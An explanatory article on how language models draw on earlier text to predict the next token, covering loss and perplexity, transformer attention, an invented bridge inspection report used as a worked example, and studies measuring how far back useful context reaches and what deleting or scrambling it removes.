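# Cues in the input text that guide a language model's next-token predictions across long documents

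## How a language model uses the text before the next word

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. Chatbots are language models with further training. The text is the conversation so far, and the program writes its reply by picking a word from those probabilities, adding it to the text, and predicting again. The text before the next word can run to hundreds of thousands of words. Changing one name on the first page may completely change a prediction on the last page, while deleting a whole paragraph in between may have no effect. Researchers study which features of the earlier text affect a prediction, and how.

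### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Punctuation marks and line breaks are also tokens or parts of tokens. Most tokens in English are whole words, but text in other languages is split into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title by Einstein. The context is all the tokens before the one being predicted, including any instructions from a user.

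A language model outputs a predictive distribution, which gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For the context "So long and thanks for", Jurafsky and Martin show a simplified distribution in which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real model would also spread some probability over tens of thousands of other tokens.

Loss measures how badly a prediction turned out. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the next word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, which is 0.82 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 1.18 bits with base-2 logarithms. If the next word is "that", the loss is 2.53 nats, or 3.64 bits. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Loss is also called code length, because an ideal compression program using the model's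 probabilities would need about that many bits to store the token. The losses in a document add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole document, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that define it, to reduce the average loss.

Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the average loss in nats. One can read it as the number of equally likely options that would make the next word just as hard to predict. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, gives an example in which the language has only the words "red", "blue" and "green", and the test text is "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3. A model that gives "red" 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89, although all three words are still possible at every step.

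The same chapter shows that even a little context helps prediction. It compares three very simple models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962. Using one previous word lowered this to 170, and using two lowered it to 109. The first word of context therefore reduced the loss by about 1.7 nats per word, and the second reduced it by about another 0.4.

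Perplexity depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, so Jurafsky and Martin warn that it is best used to compare models that share a tokenizer. Average loss can also hide the effect of a strong cue. If a name on page 1 reduces the loss on one token in a thousand from 7 nats to nearly zero, the average loss falls by only about 0.007 nats.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all recent large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned for that token during training. It also encodes each token's position. The simplest design adds a second vector for the position to the embedding, while other designs build relative position into the attention step described below.

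The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from 12 in small models to 96 or more in large ones. The vector at one token position after a given layer is the hidden state there. Each layer adds to the hidden state and does not replace it, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

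where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. The attention term is the one that matters most for long documents, because attention is the only part of a transformer that brings in information from other positions.

Each layer has several attention heads working side by side. A head multiplies the hidden state at every position by three matrices of weights, which gives a query, a key and a value for that position. To update position $i$, the head compares the query at $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$:

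$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j(\text{score}_{ij}), \qquad \text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big) W^O$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their total, so the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1. The head then averages the value vectors using those weights, and a fourth matrix, $W^O$, turns the average into a vector that the model can add to the hidden state at position $i$.

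The words "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", not "is". At the position of "cabinet", an attention head might give "keys" a score of 3 and each of the other four tokens a score of 0. The softmax would turn these scores into a weight of 0.83 for "keys" and about 0.04 for each of the others. If the value vector at "keys" encodes that the noun is plural, most of what the head adds at "cabinet" is that information, and later steps can use it to favour "are".

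Queries and keys determine where a head gets its information, and values and the output matrix determine what it passes on. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this decomposition. In a one-layer, attention-only model, multiplying the matrices together shows the head's effect on the output. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) gives the product as $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, a table that lists how much attending to each token would raise or lower the score of every possible next token. In deeper models, later layers transform the head's output, so the table describes only part of its effect.

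After attention, a feed-forward network processes the hidden state at each position separately. It can combine information the attention heads have gathered, such as "plural subject" and "verb comes next", but it cannot read from other positions.

To predict the next token, the model uses only the last token's hidden state from the final layer. It multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into a probability distribution. Text on page 1 can therefore affect a prediction on page 50 only if information from it reaches that one vector, either directly through an attention head or in several steps through positions in between.

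### An example document

The short inspection report below is invented. Its lines wrap at 60 characters.

```
HARROW LANE BRIDGE: INSPECTION REPORT

1. Scope
Teresa Valdrin inspected the bridge on 14 May. The river was
low, and she reached all four piers on foot.

2. Findings
The deck and the railings are sound. Valdrin found no cracks
in the girders, but three of the piers need repair:
- Pier 1: rust on the lower bolts
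- Pier 2: a split drain pipe
- Pier 4: loose stones at the base

3. Recommendations
The loose stones at pier 4 are a sign of scour, and the next
flood could make it worse. Teresa Valdrin advises the county
to place new rock around the pier before winter and to
repeat the inspection in the spring.
```

A reader given everything up to "Teresa" in the last section could easily guess the next word and would know why. To show that a model makes its prediction for the same reason, we need a definition and a test.

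### What makes a feature a cue

A feature of the context is a cue for a prediction if changing the feature changes the predictive distribution. This definition borrows from the philosophy of science. Millière and Buckner give the general version in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, where X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability distribution while everything else stays fixed. In the bridge report, one could replace "Valdrin" with "Moreno" throughout the first two sections and compare the probabilities of the two surnames after "Teresa" in the third. If the probability of "Valdrin" falls and that of "Moreno" rises, the earlier surname was a cue.

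Research on machine translation already uses the word "cue" in a similar way. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) describes a method that finds the output words that depend on context, then traces each of them back to "contextual cues" in the earlier text. French, for example, has two words for "they", and a translator often needs the earlier sentences to choose the right one. In one of the paper's examples, the model without context writes "Sont-ils à l'hôtel?" ("Are they at the hotel?"), with the masculine pronoun.

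Text counts as a cue in this sense only if the particular model can use the information in it. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (O'Connor and Andreas, 2021) describes a hypothetical context that contains a user's password in hashed form, that is, scrambled by a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. In principle, the hash greatly narrows down the password, but no practical predictor can exploit it, so changing the hash would not usefully affect the prediction of the password.

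Almost any edit shifts the distribution slightly, so applying the definition in practice requires considering the size of the change and what one measures. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, separate an earlier token's effect on the logit of one chosen word from its effects on the whole predictive distribution and on the model's confidence. These effects can differ, since an edit might leave "Valdrin" the most likely word but reorder all the alternatives.

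Redundancy is a harder problem. If two features are each enough to produce a prediction, changing either one alone has no effect, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that methods based on changing one thing at a time systematically miss such causes, and that redundancy is very common in neural networks. It is common in documents too. If "river" is replaced in the bridge report, "bridge", "piers" and "flood" still point to the same subject. A null result from a single edit is therefore weak evidence that a feature doesn't matter, and the sensible next step is to change the possible causes together.

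A feature of the text, the model's representation of it and the rule that makes it affect predictions are three different things. In a report wrapped at 60 characters, the feature is the maximum line width, which is evident from where the line breaks fall. The representation is in the hidden states, where some pattern of numbers may stand for "about 60". The rule is in the weights, which determine that such a pattern, together with a nearly full line, raises the logit of a line break. Rewrapping the report at 40 characters would change the feature and presumably the representation, but not the rule, because a model's weights do not change while it processes text. Jurafsky and Martin make the same point about in-context learning, the improvement in prediction that comes from earlier text alone, during which only the context and the network's internal activity change.

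Finding a representation does not show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not use the word. To show that a pattern in the hidden states matters, researchers have to alter it and see whether the prediction changes accordingly. It would be good evidence if replacing the pattern for "about 60" with the one for "about 40" made the model break lines early while the text stayed the same.

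### Direct cues and evidence about the document

Some cues contain the next token. When "Teresa" appears again, a model can find "Teresa Valdrin" in section 1 and copy what followed the first name. Attention heads known as induction heads do this copying. Other cues indicate what sort of document the model is reading without containing the next token. Genre, topic, author and layout are latent variables, which are unstated properties that affect the wording throughout a document. A model that has inferred it is reading an engineer's report can raise the probability of many related words, including words that have not appeared yet.

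*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) gives an example in which some friends meet in a bar and order a ... The next word is probably "beer" or "cocktail", although the last few words alone would also allow a three-course menu. One can say that the word "bar" stays relevant over a long distance, or that the document has a latent context, "friends in a bar", which makes drinks more likely from then on. Kong and colleagues base their mathematical model on the latent context. Each next-token probability is proportional to a product of two factors. The first is the same for all documents and covers short-range regularities, such as "the weather was" being followed by "nice" and not by "cat". The second differs from document to document, and a language model can learn it only from the current document.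 Kong and colleagues chose this simplification to make proofs possible and do not present it as a realistic generator of text.

*CUE Vectors* (2022) gives a rough idea of how much direct cues and latent evidence each help. It compared a language model with and without extra context, such as the previous sentence and the article's title. About 30% of the tokens to be predicted had already appeared in that context, and their log likelihood improved by 74%. The log likelihood of the other 70%, which the model could not have copied from the context, improved by 26%. This shows that context helps well beyond repetition, though the split does not exactly match the one between direct cues and latent evidence, because a common word like "the" will appear in the context whether or not the model copies it.

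Replacing a word with another of the same kind is a better way to distinguish a direct cue from evidence about a latent variable. If the word is a direct cue, the prediction should change to match the replacement, so a model that reads "Moreno" in section 1 should expect "Moreno" in section 3. The replacement should make little difference if the word is evidence about a latent variable. For example, the report is still about a bridge over water after "river" is changed to "stream".

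Four tokens in the bridge report show the range.

| Token to predict | Earlier features that could help | Kind of cue |
|---|---|---|
| "Valdrin" after "Teresa" in section 3 | "Teresa Valdrin" in section 1; the surname alone in section 2 | Direct |
| "3" at the start of the third heading | The headings "1. Scope" and "2. Findings"; the end of the list | Evidence about layout |
| "scour" after "a sign of" | "bridge", "river", "piers", "loose stones at the base" | Evidence about topic and genre |
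| The line break after "winter and to" | The length of earlier full lines; the length of the current line | Evidence about layout |

Engineers use "scour" to mean the erosion of the riverbed around a pier by moving water. The word has not appeared earlier in the report, so the model cannot copy it. To predict it, the model must have been trained on text where "scour" appears near mentions of bridges and loose stones.

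The model can't get the heading number 3 by copying alone, because the digit 3 appears nowhere earlier in the document. Copying from the previous headings would give 1 or 2, and copying the most recent number in the list would give 4. The earlier headings are evidence that the sections are numbered in order, but the knowledge that 3 follows 2 has to come from the model's weights.

The line break is the most unusual of the four because it depends little on any single earlier word. The four full lines above it each have exactly 60 characters. Headings, list items and the last lines of paragraphs also end in line breaks, but they end early for other reasons and are little help in estimating the width. The current line has 54 characters, which leaves room for a short word, but a space and "repeat" would bring it to 61. To predict the break with confidence, a model needs an estimate of the width,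 a count of the characters so far, and some idea of the word that comes next.

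## How far back the useful information lies

The simplest way to find out whether distant text helps a prediction is to give a model more of it and measure the loss. Some researchers run a model once over a long passage and record the loss at every position. The 3,001st token has 3,000 tokens of context, so one run gives a curve of loss against context length. But each point on the curve comes from different tokens, and tokens late in a document may be easier to predict for reasons unrelated to the longer context. Other researchers choose a set of target tokens and have the model predict each one several times, with different amounts of the earlier text cut off. This keeps the targets the same but needs a new run for every length.

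### Loss keeps falling for thousands of characters

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used the single-run method on four models. Three were open models from large developers (OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B), and the fourth was a model with 1.7 billion weights that the researchers trained themselves. Their main test text was 30,000 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages. Each passage was 4,096 tokens long, or 2,048 for their own model. Because the models split text into tokens differently, the researchers measured context in characters and loss in bits per character. A token in C4 averages nearly five characters, so 10,000 characters is about 2,100 tokens.

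The measurement is a modern version of a game from around 1950 in which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a text. Shannon took the results to mean that uncertainty levels off after about 100 characters of context. On web pages, the four models' loss drops steeply at first and then slowly, but it is still falling at around 10,000 characters. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four curves are almost identical. The researchers' own model, which had at least a hundred times less training data, has a higher loss, but its curve has a similar shape.

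Some of the fall in loss may occur because web pages end in more predictable text, but this probably doesn't explain all of it. Scheibner and colleagues cut long Wikipedia articles into several passages, so that many passages started partway through an article, and the loss still kept falling well beyond 1,000 characters. Memorisation could also contribute, since a model may recognise a page from its training data more easily after reading more of it. The tests also covered BBC news articles, whose dates make it possible to choose text newer than the training data, and the researchers report a continuing fall as the general trend. They leave open whether the differences between genres come from the texts or from what the models trained on.

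Poetry is the exception. Its loss is much higher than that of web pages or Wikipedia, and it seems to reach a real plateau, possibly because most poems are short, so a 2,048-token passage may contain several unrelated ones.

The average also hides a change in the spread of predictions. For each token, the researchers computed the entropy of the predictive distribution, which is the model's expected loss if its probabilities are right. As the context grows, more tokens have an entropy near zero, meaning the model is almost certain of the next token. The entropy of the other tokens falls slowly. These two changes contribute about equally to the fall in the average. Spelling and grammar don't produce the same near-certainty at short context lengths. Very small losses also become more common as the context grows, so the near-certain predictions are mostly right, although Qwen3 was somewhat overconfident,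 with an average entropy lower than its average loss.

Scheibner and colleagues also tracked their own model through training. Its loss at short context lengths came close to its final value early, while its loss at long ones fell much more slowly.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer a possible explanation. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, roughly as $n^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ depends on the text. In a training set of $P$ tokens, chance alone produces apparent links of about $1/\sqrt{P}$. A model can learn a real link only if it stands out from this noise, so the greatest useful distance $n^*$ is where the two are equal:

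$$(n^*)^{-\beta} \approx P^{-1/2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n^* \approx P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ were 1, a model would need 100 times as much text to learn to use context 10 times further back. The researchers trained small models from scratch on different amounts of text, and the losses followed the predicted pattern. For a given dataset, the loss also fell with context length at about the same rate in three transformer designs, which suggests that the rate depends mostly on the text. However, the formula describes the effect of the amount of training data, not progress within one training run, so it is consistent with the late gains in the other study but doesn't prove what caused them.

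### A check that uses no model

A model's loss could fall because of some quirk of the model, so Scheibner and colleagues also looked for long-range structure by counting characters. For each distance $d$, they counted how often every pair of characters $c$ and $c'$ occurred exactly $d$ characters apart. They then computed the mutual information

$$I(d) = \sum_{c,c'} Q_d(c,c') \log_2 \frac{Q_d(c,c')}{Q(c)\,Q(c')}$$

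where $Q_d(c,c')$ is the frequency of the pair and $Q(c)$ is the overall frequency of one character. If the two characters were independent, the fraction would be 1 for every pair and $I(d)$ would be zero. A positive value means that seeing one character helps a little in guessing the other. On a page of football scores, for example, a digit in one place makes a digit 3,000 characters later more likely.

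Counting characters instead of tokens keeps the number of pairs manageable. The study's 93 characters form 8,649 pairs, while OLMo 2's roughly 100,000 tokens would form about 10 billion. With about a billion samples, the error from chance was far below 0.0001 bits.

Most of the mutual information disappears within 5 to 10 characters, but a small amount remains at distances of thousands of characters. In C4, this remaining amount falls roughly as $d^{-0.12}$, where $d$ is the distance, so it is still more than half as large at 100 times the distance. In Wikipedia, it is smaller and seems to drop faster beyond about 1,000 characters. This matches the loss curves, which fall faster for C4 than for Wikipedia at long context lengths.

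The check shows that the text has long-range structure, but it doesn't show that distant characters help once a reader has seen everything in between. If each sentence depended only on the one before it, the first sentence would still be weakly linked to the last. The loss curves are better evidence that distant text helps, because the models' input includes everything in between and the distant text still lowers their loss.

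Even so, the distant text may only add evidence about a latent variable, such as the document's topic or style, rather than contain direct cues. De Giuli (2026) tested this idea on the same curves in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*. In De Giuli's model, each document has its own hidden grammar, with some rules switched on and others off. A reader learns that a rule is on when the document first uses it. New rules appear less and less often, so each further token teaches the reader less, and the loss falls ever more slowly towards a floor. For OLMo 2, the fitted floors are 0.72 bits per character for C4, 0.69 for Wikipedia and 1.20 for poetry.

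The fits are good over most of the range, so hidden document properties could account for much of the slow decline. But De Giuli read the data off published graphs and adjusted some fits by hand, and the curves for Llama and Qwen keep falling where the fitted curves have nearly flattened. Scheibner and colleagues also considered a latent variable. They argued that if the loss has no plateau, the uncertainty that remains once the variable is known would have to be very small, less than half a bit per character. It is hard to tell without longer texts whether the loss has a floor above that level.

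### Most confident predictions need few tokens

Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, asked a different question: how little text does a model need to get a prediction right? They define the minimal context length (MCL) of a context $s$ with actual next token $t$ as

$$\text{MCL}(s \mid t) = \min\{\ell : \text{top}(s_{-\ell}) = t \ \text{ and } \ p_1(s_{-\ell}) - p_2(s_{-\ell}) \ge 0.2\}$$

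Here $s_{-\ell}$ is the last $\ell$ tokens of the context, $\text{top}$ is the model's most likely next token, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of its most likely and second most likely tokens. The most likely token must be correct, and its probability must be at least 20 percentage points higher than the second's.

To find this length, the researchers first blocked attention to everything except the last 32 tokens. If the model failed either condition, they widened the window until it met both, adding 16 tokens at a time in texts of about 1,000 tokens and 64 at a time in texts of 6,000 to 7,000. Unlike deleting the text, blocking attention left each token's position number unchanged. They sampled about 10,000 contexts from each of six document collections and tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

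In the long documents (government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters), 75 to 80% of the sampled predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens. The researchers tested windows of 32, 96, 160 and so on, so one of the two smallest was enough for these predictions. The rest needed more context and formed a long tail. The researchers found the same pattern in computer code, mathematical text and Wikipedia articles in eight languages.

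These percentages cover only cases in which the model predicted the actual next token correctly and confidently, because Vakilian and colleagues left out the rest, for which MCL is undefined. This excludes many of the tokens for which distant text could matter. Suppose a detail on page 1 raises the probability of the right word from 1% to 10%, while another word stays at 30%. The loss falls by 2.3 nats, but the case is excluded because the model still gives the wrong word a higher probability.

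MCL also doesn't measure any improvement after the first success. With 32 tokens of context, a model might give the right word a probability of 0.5 and the runner-up 0.3, which is enough to pass. With the full context, the right word's probability might rise to 0.95. The loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.05 nats, but the MCL would still be 32.

The researchers therefore tried a second criterion, which compares the whole predictive distribution from a short window with the one from the full context. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and allowed a distance of at most 0.1 or 0.2. Moving two equally likely options from 50:50 to 70:30 gives a distance of about 0.15. This criterion doesn't depend on the actual next token, so it can also cover predictions that turn out wrong. The results for LLaMA-3 depend on which criterion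 is used.

| Text | Window | Correct and confident | Whole distribution close to full-context one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | Last 96 tokens | 75% | 36% |
| News articles | Last 64 tokens | 81% | 45% |
| Wikipedia | Last 64 tokens | 78% | 32% |

In the government reports, text more than 96 tokens back noticeably changed the probabilities in nearly two thirds of cases. But under the looser limit, most contexts needed only a modest part of the text. Under the stricter limit, many needed nearly all of it, though these were mainly short contexts of up to 200 tokens.

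A short minimal context also doesn't show that the rest of the text had no effect on the prediction. In the bridge report, the last 32 tokens up to the final "Teresa" contain neither of the earlier mentions of "Valdrin". If the sentence just before contained "Valdrin", a short window might be enough, but the mention in section 1 could still affect the prediction when the model is given the whole report.

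### An earlier plateau at 2,000 tokens

A few years ago, distant text seemed to help much less. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) studied the Routing Transformer, which could read about 8,000 tokens and was then among the best models for long books. The researchers kept the target tokens fixed and varied the amount of earlier text. On books published before 1919, perplexity stopped improving beyond about 2,000 tokens of earlier text.

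Some tokens did benefit from text further back. Those that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, which the model could copy only from distant text, benefited most clearly. Their perplexity kept falling as the context grew to the full 8,000 tokens. The perplexity of rare tokens fell slightly, from about 1,200 to 1,180, but rose back when the context extended beyond 5,000 tokens. Novels and other continuous narratives benefited more than magazines and textbooks.

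The researchers also found a case in which the model did more than copy earlier text. In one novel, the heading "Chapter V" came 2,300 tokens after "Chapter IV". When they changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the later "V" rose by more than 10. The model had been using the earlier number to predict the next one. Such cases were too rare to affect the average.

When a model's predictions stop improving with longer context, the more distant text may still contain information that a better model could use. The Routing Transformer levelled off at 2,000 tokens, but only the top two of its 22 layers had attention heads that could pick out distant text by its content, and the rest attended only to nearby tokens. Sun and colleagues note that earlier models levelled off even sooner, at about 200 words for one type of recurrent network and 1,000 tokens for a small transformer. With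 newer models, *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that perplexity kept falling as the context grew from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens.

The studies also conflict less than they seem to, because they measure distance in different units. Scheibner and colleagues' 10,000 characters are about 2,100 tokens, which is roughly where the Routing Transformer levelled off.

### Few tokens can move the average

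If most predictions need only the last 96 tokens, how can the average loss keep falling over thousands? Suppose that 80% of tokens have a loss of 1.0 with or without the distant text, while the other 20% fall from 4.0 to 3.5 when the model can see it. The average loss goes from

$$0.8 \times 1.0 + 0.2 \times 4.0 = 1.6 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.8 \times 1.0 + 0.2 \times 3.5 = 1.5$$

so perplexity drops by about 10%, although four tokens in five haven't changed at all. The two findings are compatible. The 20% in this example would also rarely enter the MCL sample, because a token with a loss of 3.5 has a probability of only 3%.

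Many other patterns would give the same fall of 0.1. For example, one token in 30 might fall from 4.0 to 1.0, or every token might improve by 0.1. The growing peak of near-certain predictions suggests that some tokens gain a lot, but *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* found that in almost all settings more than 40% of tokens improved at least slightly when the context doubled. The real pattern probably combines large gains for a few tokens with small gains for many.

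This makes the average a poor test of whether a model can use long documents. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, found that distant text strongly affects fewer than 10% of tokens in government reports. They proposed LongPPL, which is perplexity computed only on tokens that depend on distant text. A strong model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, selects these tokens by predicting each one twice, once with a long context and once with a short one of 4,096 tokens. With the settings in their experiments, a token counts if it meets two conditions:

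$$\log p(x \mid \text{long}) - \log p(x \mid \text{short}) > 2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log p(x \mid \text{long}) > -2$$

The long context must make the token more than 7.4 times as likely and raise its probability above 13.5%. A rise from 5% to 50% would qualify. The second condition excludes tokens that remain hard to predict even with the full context.

The researchers compared LongPPL on 50 government reports with scores on three tests of long-document ability. Lower perplexity should go with higher scores, so a good measure should have a correlation near −1. Ordinary perplexity had correlations of −0.11, 0.31 and 0.33, while LongPPL had −0.97, −0.85 and −0.83. Giving more weight to the relevant tokens without excluding the rest worked less well than LongPPL, with correlations of −0.43, −0.21 and −0.17.

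A training experiment supports the same idea. When Fang and colleagues further trained a Llama 2 model with more weight on tokens that depend on distant text, its accuracy on one retrieval test rose to 46% after 200 steps, compared with 24% for ordinary training. Most of the other gains were smaller, and a few results were slightly worse.

LongPPL misses some tokens that distant text clearly helps predict. A token whose probability rises from 1% to 10% fails the second condition, and one whose probability rises from 40% to 80% fails the first. Which tokens it selects also depends on what information the selecting model can use. The score becomes unstable when few tokens qualify, so *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips texts with fewer than 10 qualifying tokens.

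None of these measurements shows which feature of the distant text helped. In a 50-page version of the bridge report, the loss on page 50 might fall once the model can see page 1. But page 1 contains the inspector's name, the subject, the section numbering, the formal style and the line width, and cutting the page removes them all. The improvement might come almost entirely from predicting one surname, or from slightly better guesses at hundreds of ordinary words. To find out, a researcher would have to remove the name but keep the style, or scramble the sentences but keep the words.

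## Experiments that delete or scramble earlier text

The simplest experiments damage part of a trained model's context and measure how much worse its predictions get. Khandelwal and colleagues did this in 2018 with a recurrent network, an older type of language model. In 2021, O'Connor and Andreas pointed out a problem with this design. Ordinary English training data contains very little scrambled text, so if scrambling raises a model's loss, the text may have lost information the model needs, or the model may just handle unfamiliar input badly. O'Connor and Andreas therefore trained a separate model on each kind of damaged text and tested it on the same kind.

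### Usable information

Their measure builds on usable information, a quantity that Xu and colleagues had defined in 2020. It is the amount by which some text $X$ can lower the loss on a target $Y$, for the best predictor of a given type:

$$I(X \to Y) = \min_{p}\, L_p(Y) \;-\; \min_{p}\, L_p(Y \mid X)$$

The first term is the lowest average loss that a predictor of that type can reach without $X$, and the second is the lowest it can reach with $X$. The hashed password described earlier, for example, has almost no usable information for a language model. To estimate the quantity, one trains a model with $X$ and another without it, then subtracts their losses on new text.

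Damaging $X$ removes some share of this information. O'Connor and Andreas call that share the ablated information:

$$A = \frac{L_{\text{damaged}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{near}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

Each $L$ is the loss of a separately trained model, and all three models get the nearby text intact. The "full" model also gets the distant text intact, the "damaged" model gets a damaged version of it, and the "near" model gets none of it. If the losses are 3.00 nats for the full model, 3.04 for the damaged one and 3.10 for the near one, the intact distant text lowers the loss by 0.10 nats. The damage undoes 0.04 nats of that reduction, so $A$ is 40%. A value of 100% would mean that the damaged text is no better than no distant text.

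The researchers trained all the models from scratch on about 103 million words of Wikipedia, using the GPT-2 architecture. They damaged 512 tokens, left the next 512 intact and measured the loss on the intact ones. They call the first 256 intact tokens the mid-range condition and the other 256 the long-range condition, so at least 256 intact tokens separate the damage from each long-range target. Each result is an average over two training runs, and the project took about 100 runs.

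### Word order, topic and nouns

| Change to the 512 earlier tokens | Information removed, mid-range | Information removed, long-range |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle groups of three words across the whole text | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle groups of three words within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle the words inside each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
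| Substitute earlier text from the same article | 55% | 69% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Keep only nouns | 20% | Below 0% |

Shuffling all the words harms predictions far more than shuffling the sentences, especially at long range. Predictions seem to depend on words staying near their original neighbours, but the order of the sentences hardly matters. Copying may explain this. Shuffling all the words of the bridge report would leave "Teresa" and "Valdrin" far apart, so an induction head could no longer find the surname just after the first name. Shuffling the sentences would keep the two words together, and so would deleting everything except nouns. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure copying directly.

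The substitution tests whether distant text helps mainly by revealing the topic. O'Connor and Andreas replaced the 512 tokens with the 512 just before them in the same article, which would usually share the subject, vocabulary and style. This kept only 45% of the usable information at mid-range and 31% at long range. These figures probably overstate the value of topic and style, because the substitute text may also contain some of the same names. But the substitution also leaves a gap in the text, which could hurt predictions just after it for reasons unrelated to topic.

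Deleting everything except the nouns removed only 20% of the information at mid-range, and keeping the verbs as well reduced the loss to 13%. At long range, models trained on the nouns alone made slightly better predictions than models trained on the full text. Deleting words can't add information, so the researchers suspect overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training text that don't carry over to new text. A shorter list of important words has fewer such details. Keeping only names and quantities worked less well than keeping only nouns, so ordinary nouns such as "bridge" and "girders" must also help.

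The paper's abstract overstates these results. According to the abstract, shuffling words within sentences and deleting everything except nouns each remove less than 15% of the usable information at both distances. In the body of the paper, shuffling within sentences removes between 14% and 55%. The 55% loss occurs at long range when the words in each sentence are put in completely random order. Keeping only nouns removes less than 15% at long range but not at mid-range.

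The percentages are also shares of a small improvement. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by roughly 4%, which is a drop in loss of about 0.04 nats per token. Shuffling the sentences at long range would therefore raise the loss by less than 0.01 nats per token, and shuffling all the words would raise it by about 0.03.

O'Connor and Andreas also took a model trained on normal text and damaged its context only at test time. Deleting words by part of speech raised this model's loss considerably, even though the experiments with retrained models had shown that the remaining words held most of the usable information. Much of the harm must therefore have come from the unfamiliar form of the text.

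Retraining, however, measures what a model could learn to get from the damaged text, not what an ordinary model gets from the intact text. A model trained on lists of nouns might learn to use them in ways that an ordinary model never does. If a cue is a feature whose removal would change a particular model's prediction, damaging the text at test time is a more direct test, though its results are harder to interpret.

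### Which tokens gain from a longer context

Researchers can also leave the text intact and measure which predictions improve with more context. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* compared each token's probability before and after each doubling of the context from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. The test used six long books and three models with 6 or 7 billion weights (Yi, YaRN and LongLoRA), each adapted in a different way to read more than 100,000 tokens.

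Nouns and adjectives gained most, while function words (such as "of" and "they") and punctuation usually gained least. The first piece of a word also gained more than the later pieces, except in function words. If a tokenizer splits "Valdrin" into "Val", "dr" and "in", the model has to use the context to predict "Val", but "Val" then helps it predict the rest.

Repetition was also linked to larger gains. For each token, the researchers compared how often the five-token phrase ending with it occurred in the added text and in the original context. Tokens whose phrases were relatively more common in the added text tended to gain more, with rank correlations between 0.31 and 0.53 (1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly). This correlation is consistent with copying but doesn't show that copying caused the gains. Text that repeats a phrase is also likely to share a subject with the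 current passage, and the researchers did not remove the repeated phrases to see whether the gains disappeared.

The paper also concludes that tokens rare in training data are more sensitive to context length than common ones, but the evidence for this is unclear. When the added text did not change the relative count of the phrase, the correlation between a token's frequency and the size of its change in loss was between 0.33 and 0.46. Taken at face value, a positive correlation means that common tokens changed more, so either the paper has a sign error or the conclusion is wrong.

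Longer context made many tokens harder to predict. When the context doubled from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, 53 to 55% of tokens gained probability and 44 to 45% lost some. From 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, 40 to 45% gained and 35 to 42% lost. The average improvement is therefore the net result of many small gains and losses. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) found something similar in government reports with Llama 3.1 8B. About 25% of tokens were fairly easy to predict with the full context but even easier with only the last 4,096 tokens, while 1.4% became much easier with the full context.

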